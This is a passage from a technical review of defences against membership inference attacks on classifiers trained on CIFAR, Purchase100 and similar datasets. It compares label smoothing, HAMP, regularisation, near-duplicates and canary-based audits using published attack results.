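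MIST lowers accuracy on the exposed records. The undefended CIFAR-100 model classified all 1,000 of them correctly, the MIST model 13%, and a model trained without them 8%. The MIST model had thus learned little more about these records than if they had been absent. Deleting them instead did not give the same protection. If the other members had stayed as exposed as before, deletion would have lowered the overall TPR from 25.7% to about 20.7%, but the TPR rose to 26.5% because other records became the new outliers.

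## Do penalties on confidence and ordinary regularisation do the same job?

Most developers already use some technique against overfitting. These ordinary techniques usually bring a model's losses on members closer to its losses on non-members, which RelaxLoss and MIST are designed to do. Well-tuned combinations of these ordinary techniques remove much of the average leakage and reduce accuracy only slightly. Label smoothing is less dependable. It lowers confidence on members, but in several tests it made them easier to identify.

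### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the true class and shares it among the others. With n classes and a smoothing strength ε, the target y′ is

1 − (n − 1)ε/n for the true class, and ε/n for each other class

and the trainer minimises −Σ y′ⱼ log pⱼ. With ten classes and ε at 0.1, the target for a photograph of a cat is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. A model that matches this target has an ordinary cross-entropy loss of 0.09 on the photograph. The member losses that would have piled up near zero now pile up near 0.09 instead.

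The confidence penalty keeps the original label and rewards uncertainty in the prediction. The trainer minimises

−log p − β × H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here p is the true-class probability and H is the entropy of the whole prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. With ten classes and β at 0.5, the penalised loss for a single record is lowest when p is about 0.68, where the cross-entropy is 0.39. With β at 0.1, it is lowest when p is 0.9996, so a weak penalty barely changes the final cross-entropy on a member that the network can fit completely.

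Label smoothing pushes the model harder than the confidence penalty does to spread probability evenly over the wrong classes. The smoothed loss grows without limit as any wrong-class probability approaches zero, whereas the entropy term never contributes more than β log n.

### Leakage can rise while confidence falls

An even spread of probability over the wrong classes can reveal members. Suppose a smoothed ten-class model gives a member 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class. It also gives an unseen cat 0.91 for "cat", but 0.07 for "dog" and 0.0025 for each of the remaining eight classes. The losses are identical, so a loss threshold cannot separate the two photographs. But the entropy is 0.50 for the member and 0.39 for the non-member, and an attacker who sees all ten probabilities can use that difference.

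*Membership-Doctor* (2022) offers this explanation for its results, in which smoothing strengthened the best attack on almost all of the six datasets. On CIFAR-100, the attack's average accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.8%. Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, had already run two attacks on three image tasks and concluded that smoothing consistently increases the risk.

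Later results at a low false positive rate are more mixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind Mixup+MMD and MIST, ran LiRA on the two CIFAR datasets in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023) tested Texas100 and Purchase100 in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* and reported results for the strongest of several attacks. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

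| Dataset | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, smoothed | TPR, ordinary | TPR, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| Texas100 | 54.8% | 56.3% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Purchase100 | 80.9% | 85.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |

Smoothing improved accuracy on all four datasets but increased leakage on two. On Purchase100, it also raised LiRA's TPR from 1.9% to 5.8%, an increase that the table row does not show. It cut the TPR of the strongest attack on the ordinary model, a neural network trained on known members and non-members, from 14.4% to 3.2%.

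LiRA uses only the true-class probability, so the spread over the wrong classes cannot explain its gains. Smoothing may help LiRA by pulling all members' scores towards the same value. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the scores from models trained on a record would gather around log(0.91/0.09), or 2.3, instead of drifting upwards by different amounts. If models trained without the record score it much lower, this narrower "in" distribution makes the two groups of models easier to tell apart. CIFAR-100 has many such records, since the models misclassify about 30% of unseen images. On CIFAR-10, most unseen images would score close to members. This explanation fits the results but still needs a direct test.

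### HAMP

Chen and Pattabiraman's own defence, HAMP (High Accuracy and Membership Privacy), uses much softer labels than ordinary smoothing and adds two further measures.

1. The trainer replaces each label with one whose entropy is at least a fraction γ of the maximum. For Purchase100, γ is 0.8, which gives the true class about 0.34 and each of the other 99 classes 0.0067. The most accurate setting of ordinary smoothing gave the true class 0.97.
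2. The trainer minimises the KL divergence between this soft label and the prediction, minus α × H. The second term is the confidence penalty again, with α at 0.01.
3. When a user queries the finished model, the service also runs a random input through it. It then returns the random input's probabilities, rearranged to match the ranking of the real prediction. If the real output is (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the random one is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the user receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

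The user still learns how the model ranks the classes, but not how confident it is. Chen and Pattabiraman trained Purchase100 models with every combination of the three measures and reported the strongest attack on each.

| Measures used | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 14.4% |
| Soft labels | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Entropy term | 81.1% | 3.4% |
| Altered outputs | 80.9% | 8.5% |
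| Soft labels and entropy term | 81.2% | 1.9% |
| Soft labels and altered outputs | 81.8% | 0.8% |
| Entropy term and altered outputs | 81.1% | 2.9% |
| All three | 81.2% | 0.4% |

The two training measures provide most of the protection, together cutting the TPR from 14.4% to 1.9%. An attacker who has the weights can skip the output step, so only those two would still protect the model. The entropy term is the strongest single measure, but it adds little once the other two are in place.

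Across five datasets, HAMP cut the strongest attack's true positive rate from 13.5% to 0.8% on average and lowered test accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. In these tests, the attacker knew about the defence and trained shadow models with it, but Aerni and colleagues later measured far more leakage on canaries.

HAMP's small accuracy loss is measured against an undefended model that a developer could easily have improved. Ordinary label smoothing reached 85.6% accuracy on Purchase100 and 63.2% on CIFAR-100, 4.4 and 4.3 points above HAMP respectively. Milder soft labels close much of this gap. With γ at 0.1, the full defence reached 84.5% on Purchase100. The TPR was 2.0%, still well below the 5.8% for ordinary smoothing.

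### Early stopping, dropout, weight decay and augmentation

Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted the hardest members, so their losses stay high. It can protect members well, but it can also greatly reduce test accuracy. When Chen and Pattabiraman stopped training on Purchase100 after 15 epochs, the TPR fell to 0.7%, but test accuracy fell from 80.9% to 68.6%.

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for a few units to store the details of one record. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step. A loss very close to zero requires large differences between class scores, and smaller weights make those differences harder to produce. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* reports that strong weight decay and differential privacy were the only defences that meaningfully reduced leakage, even for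 outliers.

Data augmentation randomly alters each image every time it is used in training, so the model rarely sees the same pixels twice. Cutout masks a random square. CutMix pastes a patch from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. This softens the labels, as label smoothing does, but the target changes with every blend, so training does not push members towards one shared level of confidence.

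In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues varied these techniques on one CIFAR-10 network and attacked each version with LiRA. The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on non-members divided by the average loss on members.

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 93.0% | 714 | 8.5% |
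| Crops, flips and Cutout (the standard recipe) | 93.8% | 26 | 5.9% |
| Standard recipe, 10% dropout | 92.8% | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| Standard recipe, 25% dropout | 92.2% | 3.1 | 2.2% |
| Standard recipe, 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| Standard recipe, 10 times the weight decay | 92.2% | 2.1 | 1.4% |
| Standard recipe, 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Crops, flips, rotation, colour changes and CutMix | 93.7% | 1.6 | 1.9% |
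| As above, with 10% dropout and twice the weight decay | 93.2% | 1.4 | 1.2% |

Stronger augmentation gave the best trade-off, cutting the TPR by two-thirds with almost no change in accuracy. Kaya and Dumitras had found that augmentation chosen for accuracy did not reduce the risk and that protecting members lowered accuracy, so the result depends on the type of augmentation and the attack. At 92.2% accuracy, extra weight decay protected members better than dropout did. The large effect of weight decay also strengthens the suspicion that some of the benefit of convex-concave loss comes from scaling the loss, which amounts to changing the weight decay and the learning rate.

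Augmentation can also give attackers a new signal, because a model trained on shifted copies of a photograph learns to recognise those copies too. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* reports that heavy augmentation strengthened an attack that queries such copies, even though the model generalised better. For models trained with augmentation, *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) derives the optimal attack, which judges a record by its whole set of altered copies. Li, Li and colleagues found that querying altered copies helped only when the attacker knew which augmentation the trainer had used. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues gave LiRA 18 flipped and shifted versions of each image, but no rotated, recoloured or blended ones, so a better-informed attacker might do somewhat better than LiRA did in their tests.

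### LiRA against well-trained models

In their main experiments, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The baseline copied the original LiRA experiments, with crops, flips and Cutout for images and no dropout. The anti-overfitting models used stronger image augmentation, more dropout and twice the weight decay. The transfer-learning models started from an EfficientNet-V2 pretrained on ImageNet and were trained on the new data for only five epochs.

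They trained 256 models for each configuration. Each record was in the training data for half of them, and each model was the target once, with the other 255 as shadow models. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. The table shows results for the version of LiRA that estimates a separate variance for each record.

| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
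|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 3.96% |
| CIFAR-10, anti-overfitting | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.8% | 4.62% |
| CIFAR-100, anti-overfitting | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% | 0.35% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
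| GTSRB, transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Purchase100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% | 0.52% |
| Purchase100, anti-overfitting | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

Ordinary regularisation changed the losses much as the purpose-built defences do. On CIFAR-10, the average member loss rose from 0.003 to 0.135, while the non-member loss rose only from 0.227 to 0.254. On CIFAR-100, member losses rose from 0.12 to 0.80 and non-member losses hardly changed.

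Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues conclude that this protection does not reduce accuracy, but in their own results accuracy fell by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Purchase100. The table slightly overstates the protection on CIFAR-10, because a version of LiRA with one shared variance found 3.5% of members in the anti-overfitting models and 0.8% in the transfer-learning models.

Transfer learning gave the best results, but it changed the network and the training settings as well as the starting weights. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 and started it from ImageNet weights. Accuracy rose from 94.1% to 95.1% and the TPR fell from 2.7% to 0.8%, so the change of network cannot be the only cause of the improvement. The pretrained ResNet-18 also had more dropout, a higher weight decay and a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate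 the effect of pretraining. The TPRs cover only the records used in the final training, not the ImageNet photographs.

### The loss ratio as a warning sign

Across 41 configurations, LiRA's success tended to rise with the loss ratio, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less exposed. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues suggest the ratio as an indicator of risk because developers can compute it without running an attack. It reflects differences in confidence that accuracy does not measure. Among the augmentation methods that Li, Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 with LiRA's success.

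The ratio is less useful for comparing datasets. The Purchase100 baseline has a lower ratio than the CIFAR-10 anti-overfitting model (1.70 against 1.88) but a higher TPR (4.5% against 2.7%). The CIFAR-100 baseline leaks more than the CIFAR-10 baseline, although its ratio is one-seventh as large. A ratio of 1 can mean that the model has learned almost nothing, as with the network that extreme weight decay reduced to 18.9% accuracy. Because the ratio compares averages, a few records may remain exposed even when it is low.

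### How often a positive guess is right

How far an attacker can trust an accusation also depends on π, the share of members among the candidates. The precision is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If an attacker tests 100,000 candidates, half of them members, using an attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, they correctly accuse 2,500 members and wrongly accuse 50 non-members, so 98% of the accusations are right. If only 1% of the candidates are members, they correctly accuse 50 and wrongly accuse 99, so only 34% are right.

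An outsider also has to choose a threshold without seeing the target model's scores on known members, so Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues used the median threshold from the other models. This gave the following average precision on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Intended FPR | Precision, half are members | Precision, one in ten | Precision, one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
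| Anti-overfitting | 0.1% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Transfer learning | 0.1% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |
| Baseline | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Anti-overfitting | 0.001% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Transfer learning | 0.001% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

They infer that LiRA's accusations are often unreliable against well-trained models. This is convincing at an FPR of 0.1%, but an attacker can recover much of the precision with a stricter threshold. With the shared-variance version and an intended FPR of 0.001%, accusations against the anti-overfitting models were right 80% of the time on average, even with one member per hundred candidates. That attack found only 0.64% of members, about 160 of the 25,000, but for those people the inference is fairly reliable. The right value of π depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone with a list of a clinic's patients starts with far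 better odds than someone searching the general population.

The records that LiRA flags also change when the developer retrains the model. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 anti-overfitting experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 records in at least one run, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all 12. At 0.1%, it flagged 18,132 records in at least one run and 2,748 of them (15.2%) in all 12. Part of this instability comes from counting a record as flagged in a run if LiRA caught it in even one of the 128 models trained on it.

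Rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier. The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.83, and their lists of the 500 most exposed records shared 330 records on average. An auditor who wants to find the records most in need of protection should therefore use rankings and several runs. The instability does little to protect the people in a deployed model's training data, because an attacker targets that one model, not the average of 12.

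### The standard for a purpose-built defence

Many of the earlier experiments, including those on RelaxLoss, compared a new defence with a model that ordinary techniques would have improved. HAMP's CIFAR-10 model and the anti-overfitting model from Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues both used 25,000 images. HAMP's model reached a test accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 94.1% for the anti-overfitting model. Attacks on HAMP had a true-positive rate of at most 1.2% on any dataset, lower than the 3.5% LiRA achieved against the anti-overfitting model. But the two models use different networks, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

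In tests by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, ordinary tuning cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by about two-thirds on CIFAR-10 and four-fifths on CIFAR-100 and Purchase100, and accuracy fell by less than two points at worst. This suggests that a defence tested on an untuned model must achieve larger cuts at a similar accuracy to improve on ordinary training. HAMP and MIST achieved larger cuts in their developers' own tests. Mixup+MMD does not appear to have, as it halved LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 and barely reduced it on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 1%. The original papers on RelaxLoss and convex-concave loss give no figures at a low FPR.

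A better test would add the defence to a well-tuned model and measure how much more leakage it removes than tuning alone. When a suitable pretrained model is available, little average leakage may remain. On CIFAR-10, the stronger version of LiRA identified 0.8% of members in the transfer-learning models at an FPR of 0.1%, where random guessing identifies 0.1%. The main reason to accept a purpose-built defence's loss of test accuracy would then be to protect the few records that remain exposed.

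## Can the two distributions overlap while single records stay exposed?

They can, because a pooled loss distribution doesn't show which record has which loss. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.1 under models that never trained on it and 1.0 under models that did, and a strange photograph has the reverse. Whether both are members or neither is, one photograph has a loss of 0.1 and the other 1.0. The member and non-member histograms are therefore identical, and a loss threshold does no better than guessing. But an attacker who knows each photograph's usual loss, which LiRA estimates with shadow models, can tell whether each one is a member. Chen and colleagues derived an upper bound on the AUC, but it covers only attackers who apply the same rule to every record.

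A complete swap is unlikely in practice, since a defence that raises the loss on an easy member usually raises it on similar unseen records too. A small, uniform drop in loss can have much the same effect. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues work through the case where training on any record lowers its loss by the same amount δ. Write σ_w for the standard deviation of one record's loss between training runs, and σ_b for the standard deviation of typical losses between easy and hard records. If losses are Gaussian, the gap between members and non-members, in standard deviations, is

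δ / σ_w for an attacker who knows each record's usual loss, and δ / √(σ_w² + σ_b²) for one who sees only the pooled losses

With δ at 0.3, σ_w at 0.1 and σ_b at 1, the first gap is 3 and the second is 0.3. A loss threshold then has an AUC of 0.58 and identifies 0.26% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. An attacker who compares each record with its own usual loss identifies 46% at the same FPR. RelaxLoss lowered the AUC of the loss attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.57, close to the value in this example, and an AUC that low does not rule out serious exposure of single records.

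### Leverage in linear regression

The example assumes that training lowers every loss equally, but real records differ in how much they affect the model. Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of a record's features, makes this difference easy to calculate. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, relate it to a classical quantity called leverage. For a record with features x in a dataset X, the leverage is

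h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

A record's leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is the amount the model's prediction for that record changes when the record's label changes by one unit. At a leverage of 0.5, raising the label by 10 raises the prediction by 5.

Adding a record to the training set multiplies the model's error on it by 1 − h. The loss is the square of the error, so

loss after training on the record = (1 − h)² × loss without it

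Training lowers a record's loss by about 2% if its leverage is 0.01 and by 75% if its leverage is 0.5. The leverages of all records add up to the number of features, so only a few records can have high leverage. With 10,000 records and 100 features, the average leverage is 0.01 and at most 200 records can reach 0.5. The pooled distribution may therefore change very little even though the losses of a few records fall sharply.

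To calculate how well an attacker can do, Dorseuil and colleagues assume that labels follow a linear pattern plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The model's error on a member then has variance σ²(1 − h). On a fresh observation with the same features but new noise, the variance is σ²(1 + h). The best attack on the record that uses only its loss has

TPR = F((1 + h)/(1 − h) × F⁻¹(FPR))

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the model has outputs. The formula gives these true positive rates:

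| False positive rate | h = 0.01, one output | h = 0.5, one output | h = 0.01, ten outputs | h = 0.5, ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 17.2% | 10.6% | 85.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 33.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 7.5% |

A record with low leverage is almost perfectly hidden. When the model has one output, even a leverage of 0.5 gives the attacker little at a low FPR, because errors on members and non-members both centre on zero and a non-member can easily have a tiny error by chance. With ten outputs, a non-member is much less likely to have tiny errors on all of them by chance. A large error is stronger evidence that a record was not in the training set than a small error is that it was, which matches what Carlini and colleagues found with a loss threshold on CIFAR-10.

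The table understates the exposure of a record whose features were also missing from the training data, because the ratio of the two variances is then 1/(1 − h)². At a leverage of h = 0.5, that ratio is 4 instead of 3.

The attack curve depends on leverage alone because the assumed noise is the same for every record. When the model can't capture the pattern behind some records, the size of each one's error matters too. At a leverage of 0.5, training on a record lowers its loss from 4 to 1, or from 0.04 to 0.01. Training on an unusual record therefore lowers its loss much less if the model would have predicted it well anyway.

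The fixed total also suggests why deleting exposed records can fail to reduce overall exposure. If the remaining records still span all the features, their leverages must add up to the same total as before, so they take on the deleted records' share. In the MIST experiments, deleting the 1,000 most exposed images from CIFAR-100 likewise left the overall TPR slightly higher.

### From the high-loss tail to the low-loss head

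Dodd and colleagues use another model with an exact solution, Gaussian process regression, which predicts a mean and a variance for each record. Let y be the record's true value, μ_in and σ_in the predicted mean and standard deviation after training on the record, and μ_out and σ_out the same quantities without it. The logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio is then

ln(σ_out/σ_in) + (y − μ_out)²/(2σ_out²) − (y − μ_in)²/(2σ_in²)

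The first part is the variance-ratio term, which is large when predictions for a record vary widely across models that haven't trained on it but little across models that have. If σ_out is 2 and σ_in is 0.2, this term alone makes membership ten times as likely. The other two parts measure how far training moved the prediction towards the true value. When σ_in and σ_out are equal, the variance-ratio term disappears and only this shift in the mean is left.

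Training usually reduces loss variance greatly in image classifiers. On CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs, Dodd and colleagues found that the members with the highest LiRA scores had low losses under the target model but high average losses under models that hadn't trained on them. Training had moved these members from the distribution's high-loss tail to its low-loss head, among easy non-members.

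The pooled losses can't identify these records, but they can show how many are missing from the high-loss tail. Suppose 0.1% of members and 20.1% of non-members have losses above some threshold. Members and non-members come from the same population, so 20.1% of members would also have been above it if the model hadn't been trained on them. If training pushed no member up across the threshold, it must have moved 20% of members below it. RelaxLoss's ascent steps can break that assumption.

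Across 37 image classifiers, the share of non-members above such a threshold accounted for 94% of the variation in LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The AUC of the loss attack accounted for 80%, and the gap in average loss for 56%. The average loss, which RelaxLoss controls, therefore predicts LiRA's success much less well than the tail does.

### Forty-one models trained with RelaxLoss

To see what happens as the distributions converge, Dodd and colleagues trained five network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with RelaxLoss, using target losses from 0 to 1, and analysed 41 of the resulting models. For each model, they measured the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the non-member losses and that of a Gaussian with the same mean but the spread of the member losses. This is the statistic that fell from 0.87 to 0.14 when they trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a target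 loss of 1.0. Across the 41 models it ranged from 0.07 to 0.81.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.14 is weaker evidence of overlap than it looks. Because the Gaussian takes its mean from the non-members, the statistic doesn't measure any difference between the two means. If member and non-member losses were both Gaussian with the same spread, the statistic would be zero however far apart their means were. The result shows that RelaxLoss removed most of the difference in shape, including the long tail found only among non-members, but the losses on members and non-members may still differ.

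Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA against these models, but they report only how accurately two simpler measures predicted its TPR, not the TPR itself at each target loss. The tail measure predicted it better when the two distributions differed in shape, and the AUC of the loss attack did better when their shapes were similar. This suggests that a shift in the mean accounts for most of the remaining signal in heavily defended models, as in the example with a uniform drop in loss.

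The independent re-implementation of RelaxLoss, with a target loss of 1.0, left a gap of 0.10 between the mean losses of members and non-members. That gap is small compared with the standard deviation of losses across records, which was about 0.8. But if a typical record's loss had a standard deviation of only 0.03 between training runs, the gap would be more than three standard deviations for an attacker who knew each record's usual loss. The pooled histograms don't show the variation between runs, so a defender has to train several models to measure it.

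The simpler measures also cannot show that a defended model is safe, because their error in predicting the TPR can be larger than the TPR itself. When Dodd and colleagues used the shape statistic to choose between the two measures, the typical error was 6 percentage points across 83 models, 41 of them trained with RelaxLoss. LiRA's TPR against the well-regularised CIFAR-10 models of Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues was only about 3%.

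### Which records stay exposed

Khalil and colleagues looked for exposed records in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and 25% dropout. These techniques raised test accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8%, but the attack still had an AUC of 0.56 and an advantage of 0.154. The model classified 99.85% of its training images correctly, so an attack that only checked whether each prediction was correct would have an advantage of 0.08. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore accounts for only about half of the leakage.

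In a plot of the network's internal features, most of the members that a loss threshold identified at a false positive rate of 1% lay at the edges of their class clusters. They included images of a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large sky and a man on a horse. A method that highlights the pixels behind a decision suggested that the network recognised typical images by the general features of their class, but the exposed ones by incidental details such as the net or, in another picture, a car's rear light.

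This fits the idea that the network memorises details it could not learn from any other image. But the evidence comes from one model and a few illustrated images, and a single loss threshold is a poor way to find the records that LiRA would expose.

Dorseuil and colleagues tested a more direct way to find exposed records, using a score that combines a record's error with its leverage in the network's last layer and needs only one trained model. They checked how many of the 1% of members most exposed to LiRA were among the 5% with the highest scores. The score found 63% of them for a small CIFAR-10 network and 37% for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-20, compared with 54% and 24% for a ranking by training loss. Random selection would find 5%. The score beat training loss in seven of eight settings and took between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time needed to train 200 shadow models. But the score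 misses many exposed records, and the theory behind it is exact only for linear models.

Which records rank as most exposed also depends on how the auditor defines exposure. Dorseuil and colleagues defined it as the attack's average success on each record. Jebreel and Sánchez compared the 16 most vulnerable images at a false positive rate of 0.1% with the 16 most vulnerable at 0.001%. Many images appeared on only one list, and those on both often changed rank. A defender who protects only the records on one list may miss others that a stricter attack would find.

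### Hiding a record among near-duplicates

RelaxLoss raises the losses on members. A trainer can also close the gap by lowering the loss that a record would have if the model had never trained on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of convex-concave loss, did this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* by adding altered, correctly labelled copies of chosen images to the training data.

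Leverage explains why copies help. If a record has a leverage of 0.5 in linear regression, adding eight exact copies lowers its leverage to 0.5/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 0.1. Adding the record to a training set that already contains the copies then reduces its loss by 19%, instead of 75% without the copies, because the model has already learned from them most of what the record could add.

Liu and colleagues chose 48 CIFAR-10 images and added eight near-duplicates of each, such as shifted or rotated versions. They trained a ResNet-9 many times with and without the original images. On the 24 most exposed images, the attack's advantage fell from 0.55 to 0.11, while test accuracy stayed at about 90%. The paper defines advantage as twice the distance of the AUC from 0.5, so these figures aren't comparable with the attack advantages given elsewhere.

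Adding unrelated images of the same class lowered the advantage by only 0.03, and adding near-duplicates with the wrong label raised it by 0.24. Even one correctly labelled near-duplicate lowered it by 0.23. Correctly labelled near-duplicates protected an image mainly by raising the model's score for it when the original was absent from training (the "out" case). They raised the score less when the original was present.

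In the adaptive test, Liu and colleagues let the attacker train shadow models with the same near-duplicates and query each image along with 16 altered versions of it. On unprotected images, this attack had a TPR of 24% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 17% for ordinary LiRA. On protected images, its TPR was 1%, no better than guessing. Attacks that queried the near-duplicates, or used RMIA instead of LiRA, also had AUCs close to 0.5. This test is stronger than most purpose-built defences received from their developers, but it covers only 24 images and no FPR below 1%.

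Adding near-duplicates also seems to avoid the side effect of deletion. The average exposure of 256 other images did not measurably change, though Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the rarest ones became more exposed. They tested only a small group of records, and protecting every record with eight near-duplicates would make the training set nine times as large.

A more serious problem is that an attacker can still tell that the model trained on something very similar. When the original image was absent from the training data, an attacker could tell whether its near-duplicates had been included with an AUC of 0.69. A slightly altered copy of a patient's medical file may disclose the same diagnosis as the original, so hiding which version the model saw gives the patient little privacy. Liu and colleagues therefore present the result as a warning against using membership inference to prove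 that a model trained on one exact record, and say they are not proposing a privacy defence.

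## Do the defences hold against attacks adapted to them?

The main independent test suggests that these defences do not protect the records most at risk. Aerni and colleagues audited five defences on CIFAR-10, including RelaxLoss, HAMP and SELENA. Against these three, LiRA identified at most 6.8% of ordinary members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the auditors instead targeted canaries, which stand in for the most vulnerable records, and adapted the attack where necessary, they identified between 28.5% and 74.1% of them at the same rate. A well-tuned version of DP-SGD leaked far less than RelaxLoss or HAMP at about the same accuracy, although its formal guarantee was too weak to put a meaningful limit on leakage.

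### What was wrong with the earlier tests

Aerni and colleagues argue that developers of defences averaged leakage over whole datasets, used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence, and compared their methods with poor versions of DP-SGD.

Their argument against averaging uses the contrived defence that reveals one chosen person's membership and protects everyone else, which they call "name and shame". Averaged over random splits of a dataset D into members and non-members, any attack on it satisfies

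TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1% has a TPR of at most 0.102%, compared with 0.1% from guessing. The defence would therefore pass a test over the whole population, even though the TPR for the named person alone is 100% with no false positives.

In real models, some training images are also far more exposed than others. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and used 64 of them as shadow models to attack the rest. Over all images together, LiRA's TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. They then gave each image its own threshold, set so that the attack wrongly labelled that image a training member in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. With these thresholds, the TPR for the most exposed image was 99.9%.

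The complaint about weak attacks applies to RelaxLoss's main results, for which Chen and colleagues chose thresholds on undefended models. The complaint about DP-SGD is that the models used for comparison had low accuracy. None of the five defences' original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The defences' developers typically ran the original 2016 algorithm with enough noise for a moderate guarantee, which lowers accuracy considerably, and reported that their own method was more accurate. Aerni and colleagues argue that because these defences have no guarantee, the comparison shouldn't require one of DP-SGD either, and should be made at equal accuracy.

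### An audit built on canaries

Measuring one record's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of models, because the attack must be tested on well over a thousand models that were not trained on that record. Aerni and colleagues reduced the number of models needed by pooling the attack's guesses across 500 records.

1. They chose 500 random CIFAR-10 images to audit and put the other 49,500 in every training set.
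2. They trained 64 models with the defence, and each audited image was in the training data of exactly half of them.
3. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. The attacker therefore had shadow models with the same defence and settings as the target.
4. They pooled the 32,000 guesses. Half of these concerned non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed 16 false accusations.
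5. They repeated the audit with canaries in place of the 500 images.

The run with ordinary images gives the population-level figure that earlier papers reported. For defences with adjustable privacy settings, Aerni and colleagues chose the most private setting that kept test accuracy at 88% or above.

Good canaries must be as exposed as the most exposed natural record and must not make one another easier to learn. Five hundred photographs of boats on land would fail the second condition, because the model would learn that boats can be on land and each photograph would become less unusual. Images with random wrong labels meet both conditions, because a model can learn that a particular cat is a "truck" only by memorising it, and doing so doesn't help it learn the next wrong label.

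On undefended models, 500 mislabelled canaries gave almost the same result as the single most exposed natural image, with 64 models instead of 20,000. Pooling the 500 most exposed natural images would have understated the worst case, with a TPR of 63%. Like the canaries, the most exposed natural images are mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

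Mislabelled canaries were a poor test of memorisation for one of the five audited defences, which learns image features without labels and then trains a simple classifier on them. Its models gave the assigned label to only 1.3% of these canaries. Aerni and colleagues instead used ImageNet photographs as canaries and attacked the network that computes the features. In one version of this defence, they found 65.0% of the canaries, compared with 2.0% of ordinary members when they ran LiRA on the final classifier.

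The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%. The accuracy figures are for the models trained with canaries.

| Training | TPR, ordinary members | TPR, canaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
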